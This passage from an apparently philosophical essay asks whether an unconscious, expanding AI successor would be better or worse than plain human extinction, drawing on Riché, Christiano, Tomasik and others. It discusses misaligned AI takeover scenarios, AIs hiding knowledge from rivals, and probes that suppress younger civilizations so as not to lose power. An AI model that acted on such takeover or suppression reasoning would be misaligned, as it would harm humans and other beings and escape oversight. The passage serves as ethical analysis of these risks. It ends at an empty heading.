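This is an argument about what to do. Even if it is right, it doesn't raise q or give any reason to think that a galaxy full of aliens with strange values is better than an empty one. It works best for aliens whose plans seem dull or pointless to us, since by our own standards we lose little by leaving them room. If their plans involved torture, leaving them room would be much worse by those standards, and it would be worthwhile only if we gained correspondingly large benefits elsewhere.

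### Killing aliens and preventing them from existing

The formula gives the same weight to a happy life that the machines cut short and one that never begins. A total utilitarian, who wants to maximize total happiness minus suffering, considers this correct. On this view, most of the loss would come from beings who never exist, because many more beings could live in a galaxy over future generations than the machines could find alive there on any one day.

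Most people see a difference between killing someone and not bringing her into existence. The machines could do either, and they could also leave a civilization alive but stop it from expanding. These cases are very different if we care only about particular people. Because the machines couldn't travel faster than light, they would need more than a billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away, and hardly anybody they killed there would have been born when they set out. We would therefore ignore nearly all of the victims if we counted only those who exist now, but we would include them if we counted everyone who will exist whatever happens on Earth.

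Neither of these views gives any weight to an intelligent species that never evolves because the machines took its planet first. If a civilization survives but the machines block its expansion, the second view counts the security or resources its people lose, but not the settlers who would have been born elsewhere. To a total utilitarian, the absence of that species and of those settlers could each be an enormous loss. Someone with a suffering-focused view would count the pain of those the machines attacked, and might welcome the absence of later generations if they expected those generations to suffer.

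People who think in terms of rights would add that killing a planet's inhabitants, or taking the planet from them, is a wrong as well as a loss. It's less clear that anyone has a right to an empty galaxy they might have settled in a billion years. Someone who buys a field you had hoped to buy hasn't robbed you. But John Locke held that people who take unowned land should leave enough, and as good, for others. Machines that filled every galaxy they could reach would fail that condition, because they would leave none of those galaxies for anyone else.

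Unconscious machines may be unable to do wrong, but the people who built them can. If the builders' carelessness causes only human extinction, the victims are all on Earth, but if it also releases machines that expand into space, the victims may include beings elsewhere who had no part in the project and could never have gained from it. Someone who thinks it especially bad to endanger outsiders could rank the successor well below extinction for that reason alone.

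This could be true even if f is close to zero. A species with a single planet uses almost none of the resources of a few billion galaxies, so its disappearance would barely change f × q, even if the machines killed ten billion people on that planet. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than preventing existence therefore can't judge how serious the wrong is from the formula alone. They need to know how many inhabited planets are in the machines' path, as well as how much territory the inhabitants would eventually use.

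### Which risks to reduce

If the argument is right, AI that expands into space should rank higher among the risks to humanity than it would if space stayed empty without us. Riché draws this conclusion in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, provided that other civilizations would claim most of the resources whether or not we did, and would produce about as much value per unit as our descendants would. Someone concerned with the long-term future should then give much less priority to preventing extinction by nuclear or biological weapons. Riché notes that we would still have reason to prevent these disasters for the sake of people alive today.

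The ratio compares how bad the two outcomes are, but choosing between projects also depends on how hard each risk is to reduce. With a ratio of 3, cutting the chance of an expanding AI by one percentage point does as much good as cutting the chance of plain extinction by three. But a one-point cut in the AI risk might be more than three times as hard to achieve as a one-point cut in the extinction risk. The comparison also assumes that preventing either catastrophe would lead to a good human future, and a civilization that narrowly avoided disaster might do less well.

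Riché also recommends work on "Plan B", which would reduce the chance that AI expands into space if alignment fails. Suppose that without us, other civilizations would use 70 percent of the resources we would have used, and use them equally well, but that the AI would block all of this. Preventing the takeover is worth 1. If nobody can prevent it, keeping the AI on Earth or making sure it breaks down is worth 0.7, even though every human still dies. Preventing an extinction that leaves no AI to block others would be worth only 0.3. Plan B is worth less if other civilizations would use a smaller share, and nothing if they would use none.

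His example of such a measure is to give early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space. This preference would have to override the usual reason for expanding, which is that more resources help with almost any goal. Developers could remove the preference once they had corrigible systems, meaning ones that let people correct them.

If an AI has killed everyone, its developers evidently had little control over its goals, so they may also have failed to instil this preference. Alignment can fail partially, though, and a simple aversion to leaving Earth might be easier to instil than the whole of human ethics. Riché offers the idea as a direction for research, not as a tested method. Competition would make it harder, because if many AI systems survived us, a single one without the aversion could start the expansion.

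The argument also has an awkward implication for existing safety measures that stop only weak rogue systems. These might mostly prevent catastrophes in which AI kills everyone and then breaks down. If a more capable system took over later, the measures would have replaced extinction without a successor with an expanding successor. That is a reason to care about how later systems turn out, but hardly a reason to abandon the measures. Stopping weak systems would save everyone now alive and give people more time to make later ones safe.

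*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there, to keep people from making permanent decisions too early. A legal ban would not bind an AI that had taken over, but it might help indirectly if it left fewer spacecraft and off-world factories for the AI to seize.

In a 2023 comment on Ord's chapter, quoted in the notes to *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, MacAskill wrote that if aliens will settle the Milky Way anyway, preventing human extinction changes how interstellar resources are used, but not whether they are used. He added that if alignment fails, "we can still make the future better or worse." In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good, he said that an AI with goals we don't want could have many different goals, some worse than others.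 He expected most of the benefit of shaping an AI's character to come in cases where the AI is aligned, but he thought the effect on takeovers mattered a lot too.

An aversion to disturbing inhabited planets would be one of the better goals for a misaligned AI to have. It would do little for species that the machines prevent from evolving, or for neighbours who had hoped to expand. But it would protect aliens who are alive when the machines arrive, and it might be easier to combine with the AI's other goals than a ban on leaving Earth, because the machines could still take all the empty space between inhabited planets.

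## The case that it is better because it could preserve knowledge and make later minds possible

Machines that left inhabited planets alone could also benefit later beings. Most of what humanity has learned about mathematics, medicine and keeping the peace would disappear if everyone died and nothing kept running. An unconscious civilization could store that knowledge for later minds, protect the Earth so that such minds could arise there, and might bring humans back. In the formula, stored knowledge and protection count toward k, the gain to later minds from what the machines preserve. Revived humans count toward m, the value of any conscious minds the machines make.

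The argument doesn't require the machines or their library to be valuable in themselves, because unconscious machines can still pass on knowledge that is useful to later minds. But k includes only what later minds would not have had anyway, so the case depends partly on how much knowledge would survive human extinction with no machines to preserve it.

### What would last without help

Very little of our civilization would last by accident. In *The Silurian Hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) asked whether we could tell if another species had built an industrial civilization on Earth millions of years before us. They strongly doubt that any did, but their answer applies equally well to somebody looking for traces of us millions of years from now.

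Cities cover less than 1 percent of the Earth's surface, and geologists can examine only a tiny fraction of any surface more than 2.5 million years old. Fossils are rare too. All the dinosaurs have left a few thousand nearly complete specimens, so a species as short-lived as ours has been so far might leave none. Schmidt and Frank conclude that there is little chance of finding objects or fossils from a civilization more than about 4 million years old.

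Chemical traces would last longer. Our industrial age will probably appear in ocean sediment as a layer a few centimetres thick, with unusual carbon and raised levels of metals. A natural warming 56 million years ago left a similar layer, so ours alone would not prove that anyone had lived here. Plastics might prove it, though nobody knows how long they remain detectable. Plutonium-244 from a large nuclear war might too, since its half-life is about 81 million years. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) also suggests looking for odd geological structures left by large mining operations. A later geologist who found all these traces would know that somebody had lived here, but could not use them to recover knowledge such as medicine.

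People have also built archives on purpose. The American Ceramic Society's *Ceramic tablets may help preserve the world's knowledge for future generations* describes Memory of Mankind, which the Austrian ceramicist Martin Kunze started in 2012 for readers a million years from now. A laser engraves text on ceramic tablets 20 centimetres square. Each tablet can hold about five 400-page books, and readers need only a magnifying glass. The tablets go into a salt mine at Hallstatt that slowly closes by itself. Kunze includes dictionaries, grammars and thousands of labelled pictures to help readers decipher the text, and he hands out ceramic tokens that carry a map to the mine.

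The Arctic World Archive keeps data on photographic film in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, and its operators hope the film will remain readable for about a thousand years. The Arch Mission Foundation etched a library onto thin nickel disks designed to last up to billions of years and put them aboard an Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019. The Moon has no weather and no moving tectonic plates, so disks that survived the crash might well outlast anything on Earth's surface. But a species would have to reach the Moon before it could read them, and by then it would already know much of what it could learn from them.

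### Christiano's message to the lizards

In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano discusses how to help a civilization that arises much later. He supposes that humans die out but some large animals survive, and gives the example of lizards, which might need a few hundred million years to reach our position. To be of use to them, Memory of Mankind would have to last hundreds of times longer than Kunze intends, and erosion can wear away a mountain range in that time.

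Christiano thought that getting the lizards to look in the right place would be harder than making a message last. He had expected this to be easy, but almost everything he considered failed because what is on the surface today won't be there then. Jan Kulveit made the leading suggestion, which was to use a large magnetic anomaly in Russia. Any civilization would probably notice it early, and plate movement is unlikely to shift it. Another idea was to bury thousands of copies, each with a map to all the others, so that finding one would be enough.

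The lizards would then have to understand the message. Robert Wiblin, interviewing Christiano, doubted that they could. He thought a warning that experts had drafted for nuclear waste sites would only make people want to dig. Christiano answered that a short sign is very different from a hundred million words designed to be deciphered. He said the message's writers could illustrate each of 10,000 concepts with a hundred pictures and a hundred sentences, and that the finders would probably make decoding it their most important academic project. He was less sure that beings with quite different concepts would follow the explanations, and he expected technology to be easier to convey than philosophy.

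He thought such a message could greatly change which technologies the lizards developed, because we could describe the ones we consider good on balance and leave out instructions for making weapons. The message might also help them design institutions less likely to kill everyone, though he called that more speculative. It could also warn them about AI alignment long before they would otherwise think of it.

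In *Sending a message to the future* (2018), Christiano roughly estimated that spending about $10 million on such a project would reduce the badness of extinctions not caused by AI by about 1/300. By the time of the interview, he considered $100 million more realistic. He also said that he had thought about the practical side for some hours and was no authority, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the size of benefit one informed person found plausible. If f × q is 0.7, plain extinction loses 0.3, and 1/300 of that is 0.001.

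Christiano explicitly set aside cases in which AI replaces us, so his message would be part of what remains after plain extinction. The better such messages work by themselves, the less machines could add.

### What an active caretaker could add

Unlike a stone tablet left for distant readers, an archive with a caretaker only has to survive from one round of repairs to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an archive has a 1 percent chance of perishing in any million years. If left alone, it has about a 5 percent chance of surviving 300 million years. If a caretaker keeps ten copies in different places and replaces the lost ones every million years, the archive is lost only if all ten perish within the same million years. Provided that the losses are independent, the chance of that happening at any point in the 300 million years is about three in a billion billion.

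The copies might not fail independently. A design fault in the repair machines or a gradual change in the caretaker's goals could ruin every copy. Either seems more likely than ten simultaneous earthquakes, so the true chance of failure would be far higher than calculated. Even so, constant repair is a large improvement over storing ceramic in a salt mine.

A caretaker could also solve Christiano's other two problems. It could attract attention by keeping a monument standing on the surface or by approaching the readers, so it wouldn't need a magnetic anomaly. It could study their language, translate the archive into it and answer questions. It could also release knowledge in stages, so that the readers learned about vaccines centuries before engineered viruses.

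Protecting the planet might matter more than any of this. Machines that could deflect asteroids, or shade the Earth as the Sun slowly brightens, would give animals more time to evolve intelligence. But it's hard to know which disasters to prevent. Deflecting the asteroid that hit the Earth 66 million years ago would have saved most of the dinosaurs, and might have prevented the rise of large mammals, including us.

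### Whether the machines would want to keep anything

Being unconscious would not give machines a reason to preserve human records. An AI whose goals don't include preserving human culture would keep our records only if they were useful to it. It would probably copy whatever might help and then treat the tablets, crystals and museums as raw material. The machines would gain almost nothing by recycling physical archives, which weigh very little compared with a planet, but if they were taking the whole planet apart, they would have no reason to spare the salt mine.

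Even an AI that preserved human knowledge might not share it. It might store everything humans ever wrote because it expected to meet aliens and needed examples of how evolved creatures behave. But if it treated those aliens as rivals, it would have a reason to keep its knowledge secret.

A few people have written to such an AI to try to give it reasons for restraint. Turchin (2021) wrote *Message to Any Future AI* mainly for an unfriendly AI, since a benevolent one might not need to read it. In 2023 James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller published *An appeal to AI superintelligence*. Chakrabarti (2025) revised and extended their appeal as a letter to the AI that might succeed us, hoping the letter would end up in training data. He assumes the reader neither loves nor hates humanity, and admits the attempt is probably quixotic.

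Chakrabarti was asking for the lives of humans and the ecosystem that supports them. In the comparison here the humans are already dead, so some of his arguments no longer apply and others apply in a different way:

- **Future reasons.** An AI that turns planets into computers will learn a great deal, and it may discover reasons to want humanity that it doesn't have yet. This is also a reason to keep records, and perhaps a better one, because records cost less than people. An AI could accept the whole argument, scan everything and then kill everyone.
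- **The cost of restoring life.** Keeping the biosphere might be cheaper than destroying it and rebuilding it later. Chakrabarti adds that an AI determined to destroy it should at least make sure that it can put it back. That would require a very thorough archive.
- **Judgment by others.** Aliens might distrust an AI that had exterminated its makers, and our world might be a simulation built to test the AI's behavior. An AI that has already let humanity die gets little benefit from either argument, though it could still make a better impression by looking after the animals.
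- **Data.** Humans are an actual example of an intelligent species that evolved, which might help the AI understand others. Detailed records would serve much of this purpose.
- **Low upkeep.** Maintaining the Earth would take a tiny part of the AI's resources. The same is true of a library.

These arguments are more plausible as reasons to keep a private database than to run a school. Nobody knows whether any of them would influence a superintelligence, which could think of all of them, and the replies to them, on its own.

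### Who would benefit from reading it

A young species would have the most to learn. Giving people in 1700 the germ theory of disease and a summary of what later went wrong might have saved many lives. But technology that a species didn't develop could also hurt it if its weapons improved faster than its institutions.

A civilization that can travel between galaxies probably knows much more physics than we do. It might value our history, our music or the biology of our planet, but human textbooks probably wouldn't make a large difference to its future. This is a problem for the preservation argument, because such civilizations are the most likely to use large amounts of space. The archive would most help young species that know little, and it could still matter greatly if one of them later spread through the galaxies.

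Alien civilizations older than ours might benefit more from a warning about our AI than from our preserved knowledge. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a warning while humans are still here to send it. The message would also enter the AI's training data, which might lead the AI to give more weight to evolved aliens when deciding how to treat humanity. However, if our AI turned out to be safe, aliens might distrust everything else we sent.

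Readers might also have good reason to leave the archive closed. Turchin's *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (2018) describes how a hostile alien AI could spread by radio. The AI would send lessons in its language, an offer of advanced technology, a blueprint for a simple computer, and a program to run on it, which would be another AI. Turchin also warns that extinct aliens could have left dangerous AI systems behind. A species that found a library tended by machines whose makers had all died would be wise to suspect a similar danger. If the species was too trusting and the machines destroyed it, the loss would count toward the blocked share, b.

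### How much blocking cancels the gain

An archive needs readers, and an expanding successor removes them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that later minds use the archive, and that using it improves their future by 2 percent of the value of a good human-descended civilization. The expected gain is then:

k = 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002

Suppose also that f × q is 0.7 and that the machines add nothing else. The successor is then better than plain extinction only if k is greater than b × 0.7, so b must be less than 0.002 / 0.7, or about 0.3 percent. If the machines prevented more than that share of what others would have done with the resources, the loss would outweigh the benefit of their library.

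A more generous estimate of k helps less than one might expect, because machines that block more also leave fewer readers. The following calculation allows for that. Let g be the proportion by which the archive improves what the remaining readers do with their resources. After plain extinction the value is f × q. With the successor, it is (1 − b) × f × q × (1 + g). For any positive f × q, the successor is better only if:

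**g > b / (1 − b)**

| Share of others' use blocked (b) | Improvement the remaining readers need (g) |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

The condition doesn't depend on f or q, so we can apply it without knowing how common aliens are. Machines that took half the space would have to double the value of what happened in the other half. If aliens would have done about as well as we would, it's hard to see how any library could do that. If they would have done very badly, the improvement could be larger, since a message that saved a young civilization from destroying itself might multiply the value of its future many times. But the library would have to do this for most of the surviving readers, and most of the space would probably belong to civilizations that had passed that stage long before.

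### A caretaker that does not expand

The argument is much stronger for machines that stay in one place. Their b is close to zero, so even a small gain makes the successor the better outcome. If the reachable resources are three billion galaxies, a k of 0.002 is worth as much as six million of them, so in principle the machines could even take thousands of galaxies and still leave others better off.

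Protection from natural disasters could increase k further. Suppose no aliens would ever use our region, and shielding the Earth raises the chance that a new species evolves and settles the region from 50 to 52 percent. If that species would do half as well as we would have, the expected gain is 0.01, which is five times the gain from the library. If aliens would have settled the region anyway, the gain is smaller, because the new species would mostly be replacing them.

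But the amount of territory the machines hold is only a rough guide to how much they block. A caretaker that occupied only the Solar System could keep a new species on Earth forever, and so deny it all the galaxies it would otherwise have reached. Vinding, in *From AI to distant probes*, speculates about probes descended from Earth that watch younger civilizations almost undetected. The probes study them for clues about the advanced civilizations they might meet later, and eventually stop them from reaching the probes' own level of technology, so as not to lose power. Such probes might use hardly any resources and preserve every book ever written, but they would still fail the test if they held back civilizations that would otherwise have outgrown them and filled galaxies.

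A caretaker also has to remain competent and well disposed for perhaps hundreds of millions of years, with no owner to correct it. People who could build a machine that reliably did this could probably also have built one that kept humanity alive. A caretaker is therefore more likely to arise through luck or partly successful alignment than by design. Someone who wants to help a later species would do better to start with Christiano's buried messages, which can't expand.

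### Bringing humans back

If the machines revived humanity, the extinction would have been temporary. The University of Southampton's *Human genome stored on 'everlasting' memory crystal* (2024) describes a first step, in which scientists there stored a full human genome on a crystal that can survive for billions of years. They hope it could one day provide a blueprint for bringing humanity back, if science allows. According to Smithsonian magazine's *In Case Humans Go Extinct, This Memory Crystal Will Store Our Genome*, the coin-sized crystal is intended for future species to read.

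To recreate people from a genome, machines would have to grow the first children without a mother and raise them without parents. People grown from a single genome would be genetically identical, so a healthy population would need many more genomes. This would not bring back anyone who had died, because genes contain no memories. The machines would need detailed records of individual brains for that, and almost nobody has left any.

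Turchin mentions the hope that aliens will find the remains of our civilization and resurrect us, which could happen even if no machines succeeded us. Machine successors could make this more likely by keeping better records, or less likely by keeping the aliens away.

If the machines gave revived people the freedom and resources to build a good civilization, m could approach 1 and would outweigh everything else in the formula. But an AI that cared enough to do that would have had little reason to let humanity die. It seems more likely that an AI would revive a few people for its own purposes, perhaps as experimental subjects, specimens, or go-betweens for aliens who preferred to deal with someone who had feelings. Chakrabarti suggests that an AI could show aliens the living Earth as an ornament, and a revived population could serve the same purpose.

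People kept for display could have pleasant lives, but nothing guarantees it. A commenter on the 2023 appeal worried about this even for humans who never died out. Persuading an AI to preserve people for strategic reasons might replace a risk of extinction with a risk of suffering, because those reasons don't require that the people have lives worth living. Chakrabarti notes that revived humans would trust the AI less than humans it had spared, and their distrust would be justified.

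### Minds the machines might make for other reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that an AI that was unconscious from the start would have no reason to build conscious AIs. They expect minds in the distant future to have a particular feature mainly if something that exists then wants it there. Otherwise the feature has to be the most efficient means to some other end, and they doubt that consciousness is. They point to the many fans of AI in the 2000s and 2010s who insisted that the only realistic way to build it was to copy a human brain neuron by neuron. Engineers found other ways, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there are also other ways to do most things that human minds do.

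Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an exception. Pleasure and consciousness are simple enough that an AI might come to value them by accident, perhaps because an earlier AI had built it with unusual methods. Such an AI could fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain capable of maximum pleasure. They consider this a tragedy compared with the future we could have had, but someone who thinks that only pleasure matters should consider it an enormous improvement on extinction.

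Their argument covers minds that the machines make because they want conscious minds, or because such minds are efficient tools. It is weaker for conscious minds that arise as unwanted by-products, as carbon dioxide does when people drive to work. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for a similar possibility. An AI studying human psychology might run vast numbers of simulations detailed enough to be conscious, expose them to the conditions it was studying, and delete them afterwards.

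Unconscious machines might use such simulations to predict how an alien species would respond to a threat, or to study why some civilizations destroy themselves. An accurate simulation of frightened creatures might have to contain fear, and machines that gave no weight to experience would have no reason either to leave it out or to add cruelty. Whether m was positive or negative would then depend on what they studied, and an AI preparing for conflict would probably study a lot of conflict. But it might be able to predict behavior with much cruder models that felt nothing, just as weather forecasters don't need to simulate every molecule. There is no evidence yet about which is more likely.

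Suffering could also result from a mistake in the machines' goals. Chakrabarti asks any AI that believes it shares human values, and still wants to exterminate us, to check whether a sign has been flipped in its computation. With one reversed sign, a system built to maximize happiness could maximize suffering instead. This would be far worse than suffering that arose as a by-product, because the machines would be devoting their resources to causing it.

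Suffering minds created as by-products could easily cancel the benefit of an archive on their own. With k at 0.002, this would happen if the machines used 0.2 percent of the reachable resources for minds whose lives were as bad as lives in a good civilization would be good. An expanding successor might well use that much for research. A caretaker confined to the Solar System could not, because it would have the energy of only one star. Its simulations would hardly change a total that covers many galaxies, but they could still contain more suffering minds than there have ever been humans.

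## The case that shutting other minds out prevents suffering

Suffering that the machines prevented would count in their favour, just as any suffering they caused would count against them. Suppose the civilizations they kept out of our galaxies would have filled those galaxies with suffering. Then q is negative, and an unconscious successor is better than plain extinction because it prevents that suffering. This argument does not require anyone to admire the machines or value what they make, because their only contribution is to keep other civilizations out.

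Someone might think q is negative because she expects aliens to be unusually cruel. Someone with a suffering-focused view might think so even if she expects them to be about as decent as we are.

### How much weight suffering needs

Suffering-focused views give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, but to different degrees. A mild version gives suffering extra weight when subtracting it from happiness. A strict version holds that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so a future with enough torture in it is worse than an empty one.

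Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. Most people would consider one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones an extremely good ratio. The organization still classes the event as a risk of astronomical suffering because of the enormous number of victims.

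Let H be the total happiness in a civilization, S its total suffering, and w the weight on suffering. The civilization is worse than nothing if:

**w > H / S**

If the happy and unhappy beings in the example feel equally strongly, w has to exceed ten billion before the whole future counts as bad, so a weight of 10 or even 1,000 is far too small. On mild versions, the sign of q therefore still depends on what the aliens' lives are like. On strict versions it hardly depends on that, since any conscious civilization large enough to fill galaxies would almost certainly contain some extreme suffering. The strictest version gives no civilization a score above zero, including a human one, so the formula needs a different unit, such as a fixed amount of suffering. Changing the unit doesn't affect which outcome is better.

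Anthony DiGiovanni (2021) defends the strict version by pointing to what its rivals imply. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, then a world where everyone is very happy and nobody suffers is worse than one where a much larger population lives in unrelieved agony, provided the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering somewhat more weight than happiness doesn't avoid it, because one can always add more of the barely good lives.

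The strict version also has awkward results, because if only suffering above some threshold can't be outweighed, then a pain just above the threshold matters more than any number of pains just below it. DiGiovanni accepts that every theory in this area gives up some principle that is very hard to deny, and he recommends being very uncertain about which to give up.

### Who draws the conclusion

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, comes closest to arguing for an unconscious successor. He estimates about a 70 percent chance that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. The estimate excludes happiness, so people who accept it can still think colonization would be good overall.

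Tomasik's main reason is that life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that captured much more could run far more minds. Total suffering would then rise unless suffering was exceedingly rare among them. Some of these minds might be simulated animals or soldiers. Others might be simple learning programs that do useful work inside larger systems and happen to resemble the pain circuits in our brains. Tomasik thinks total suffering would probably increase even if the colonizers were committed to helping wild creatures on every planet they reached. This could happen without malice, and the argument applies to alien colonizers as well as human ones.

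Tomasik then asks whether a paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, would reduce suffering by wiping out wild alien creatures as it spread, without adding any suffering itself. He answers "Maybe", but expects a really intelligent one to experiment on sentient creatures and to need a large workforce of possibly sentient robots. Both concerns are about suffering minds the successor might make, which belong to m in the formula. He gives no reason to reject the argument if the machines make no such minds.

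Some of Tomasik's arithmetic can be adapted to this case. He scores colonization by random aliens at −1 unless a rogue AI has replaced them, and he gives that replacement an even chance. He also considers the possibility that rogue AIs cause no suffering. On that assumption, if P is the chance that aliens come after plain extinction, the expected score for extinction is −0.5 × P. Harmless machines that kept everyone out would score zero, which is better for any P above zero. If P is 0.7, roughly the highest figure Tomasik accepts in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, the machines are better by 0.35. But Tomasik didn't make this comparison. He used these assumptions to ask whether humans should colonize space.

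DiGiovanni and Vinding supply only premises for this case. DiGiovanni concludes that preventing extinction is not clearly good, and that people should work on improving future lives instead of changing the chance that there will be any. Vinding asks in *What might we infer about optimized futures?* whether fewer or more technologically mature civilizations would mean less suffering, and leaves the question open. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* suggests that human extinction may be the lesser evil given how bad the future could be, but its contributors had committed in advance to arguing that side. None of these works claims that an unconscious successor would be better than extinction.

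### How good alien civilizations would be

For anyone who doesn't hold a strict view, whether q is positive or negative depends on the aliens. Soares gives odds for the outcomes if a random alien species took over our region with a superintelligent AI that shared its goals. He sorts these outcomes into the same categories he uses for misaligned AI, and only the dystopias are worse than an empty region.

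| Outcome | Soares's odds | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1 | 1% |
| Weak Utopia | 1 | 1% |
| Pretty Good | 40 | 43% |
| Conscious Meh | 20 | 22% |
| Unconscious Meh | 25 | 27% |
| Weak Dystopia | 5 | 5% |

He gives Strong Dystopia close to no chance. By his estimates, only about one alien future in twenty is worse than nothing, and he expects the average to be much better than nothing. These odds are as off the cuff as his others. They also exclude species that lose control of their own AI, and his wild guess is that a third of technologically advanced species do.

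Soares doubts that most advanced aliens are conscious, because human consciousness seems to him to be an accident of our evolutionary history, and he thinks a species could invent rockets without it. He puts the probability that many advanced species are sentient, rather than few, at between a quarter and a third, and gives a one-in-four chance that his thinking here contains huge mistakes. Tomasik instead thinks it moderately likely that intelligent civilizations tend to be conscious, because consciousness seems to have evolved repeatedly among animals on Earth and to be useful for planning.

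If only experience has value, unconscious aliens add nothing to q, and Soares's table is too favourable to the aliens. Many of the futures he calls Pretty Good might belong to creatures that feel nothing but have a culture he would celebrate, and on this view those futures are worth zero. The dystopias mostly remain worse than nothing, because Soares expects the worst futures, like the best, to come from conscious aliens. In the extreme case where nobody in the Pretty Good futures feels anything, only 27 of the 92 points involve much experience, and five of those 27 are worse than nothing. The chance of a bad future is still 5 percent, but bad futures now make up nearly a fifth of those that involve much experience.

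Even a small chance of bad futures can make the average negative if they are bad enough. Suppose, with invented values, that Strong Utopia scores 1, Weak Utopia 0.1, Pretty Good 0.01 and both kinds of Meh zero. Weighted by their percentage chances, the good futures total 1.5. The 5% chance of dystopia cancels this if the average dystopia scores −0.3, or −0.22 if Pretty Good scores zero because nobody there feels anything. Most of the positive total comes from the 1% chance of Strong Utopia, so the average could change sign if that off-the-cuff estimate should have been 0.2%.

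People who hold a strict suffering-focused view can't use the 5 percent figure. Even a region full of fairly happy lives, Soares's benchmark for Pretty Good, would include many people who burn to death or die slowly of painful cancers, and on the strict view their suffering makes the whole region worse than an empty one. They should therefore think the chance of a bad alien future is close to the chance that the aliens are conscious.

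### Whether aliens would be kinder or crueller than we are

Tomasik suspects that humans are more compassionate than the average civilization. We seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, which he attributes partly to parental care and trade. He admits that any technological species might have parental care and trade too, and that people tend to approve of the morals they grew up with. Simon Knutsson suggested that a species must cooperate to settle space, so those that succeed may be fairly peaceful. Tomasik replied that dictatorship or fierce loyalty to an in-group could also stop a species from fighting itself, without making it kind to outsiders.

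A less compassionate species with stranger computers might cause less suffering than human descendants would, because fewer of its creations could feel pain. According to Tomasik, human descendants would probably simulate minds similar to their own, and those are the minds most likely to suffer in a way we would recognize.

DiGiovanni considers the evidence too weak to support either side because it comes from only one species. Humans have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but we have also committed genocides and expanded factory farming exponentially. He thinks aliens may well care about suffering as much as we do if impartial concern comes from evolved cooperation and reasoning, but they may not if it is mostly an accident of culture.

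*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that powerful future agents who shape the world to their liking should do more good than harm. They will probably care about things we value or are neutral about, and it would be a strange coincidence if they valued exactly what we think is bad. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are mainly writing about our descendants, whose values they expect to be closer to ours. But aliens have no obvious reason to value exactly what we hate either, so the argument gives some reason for optimism about them too.

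The argument makes it unlikely that a civilization would fill galaxies with pain on purpose, but it does less to rule out pain as a side effect. Chickens raised for cheap meat suffer even though hardly anyone who buys it wants them to. DiGiovanni adds that good futures may need many complicated things to go right, whereas a terrible one needs only a lot of pain. He also grants that aliens whose goals had nothing to do with ours would tend to produce less of both what we consider bad and what we consider good. That would put q near zero and make the two outcomes almost equal.

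*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025) proposes that humanity's spacefaring civilization would produce about as much value per unit of resources as any other. One reason is that we may not know enough to predict whether a human origin makes a civilization better or worse. Another is that very few species may ever reach the stars, and those that do may have had to evolve similar traits to get there. Vinding's work supports only part of this. He expects the technology of advanced civilizations to become very similar as they approach the same physical limits, but he thinks civilizations with the same technology could hold a wide range of values.

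If Riché is right, aliens would do about as well as our descendants would on average. But q could still be below 1, or even negative, because the 1 in the formula stands for a good human-descended civilization and ours might not have turned out well. A person who expects humanity's expansion to be a disaster should expect the same of similar aliens, and would have reason to welcome machines that kept both out. An optimist about humanity could accept the same hypothesis and conclude that the machines would be a catastrophe.

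All of these judgments lack data. Nobody has observed an alien civilization, and we can't tell from one species how much compassion or consciousness varies among those that reach space.

### The aliens' claims

Aliens who thought their lives worth living would presumably not want machines to kill them to spare them further suffering. A view that counts only suffering has trouble accounting for that preference. On such a view, the fear and pain of a conquest would count against the machines, but quickly and painlessly destroying a flourishing planet would be an improvement if the inhabitants' descendants would otherwise have suffered for another billion years.

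People with suffering-focused views don't have to go that far, because they can give priority to preventing suffering and still think that people have a right not to be killed. Their case is then strongest for machines that take only uninhabited space, because these machines attack no one but keep future generations from coming into existence.

The philosopher David Pearce has imagined "cosmic rescue missions", in which an advanced civilization sends probes to relieve the suffering of wild creatures on other worlds. Machines that left inhabited planets alone but closed off the space around them would keep these rescuers out, which is a reason to object to them even for someone who cares only about suffering. Tomasik doubts that many missions would set off, since conservationists would want alien habitats left as they were and others wouldn't want to use the energy. If he is right, the machines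 would block few rescues.

### The objection that it would be better to end all life

If an empty galaxy is better than one with some torture in it, an empty Earth should be better than ours. A painless end to all life would then be good, and human extinction alone would not be enough because it would leave wild animals behind. Many people take this as proof that the argument is wrong.

The usual reply is that suffering-focused views don't recommend trying to bring this about. Tomasik argues for compromise with people who want to settle space, because opponents have little chance of stopping them outright and a better chance of persuading them to take precautions against suffering in exchange for support. DiGiovanni opposes deliberately raising the risk of extinction. He says it would discredit the cause and might make other catastrophes more likely. He also thinks altruists should cooperate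 with people whose values differ and allow that their own view may be wrong.

These are good reasons not to act, but they don't change how the strict view ranks outcomes. Someone who finds it absurd that a dead universe could be better than ours still has to reject that view, or weaken it until a mostly happy world counts as good. Under the weaker view, the case for the machines again depends on how happy the aliens would be.

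Views that don't focus on suffering can also have uncomfortable implications. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* combines a consequentialism that need not be suffering-focused with a decision theory that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. The combination sometimes recommends hastening human extinction. That doesn't make the conclusion more attractive, but it means that counting happiness and suffering equally isn't enough to avoid it.

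### Whether happiness counts for more

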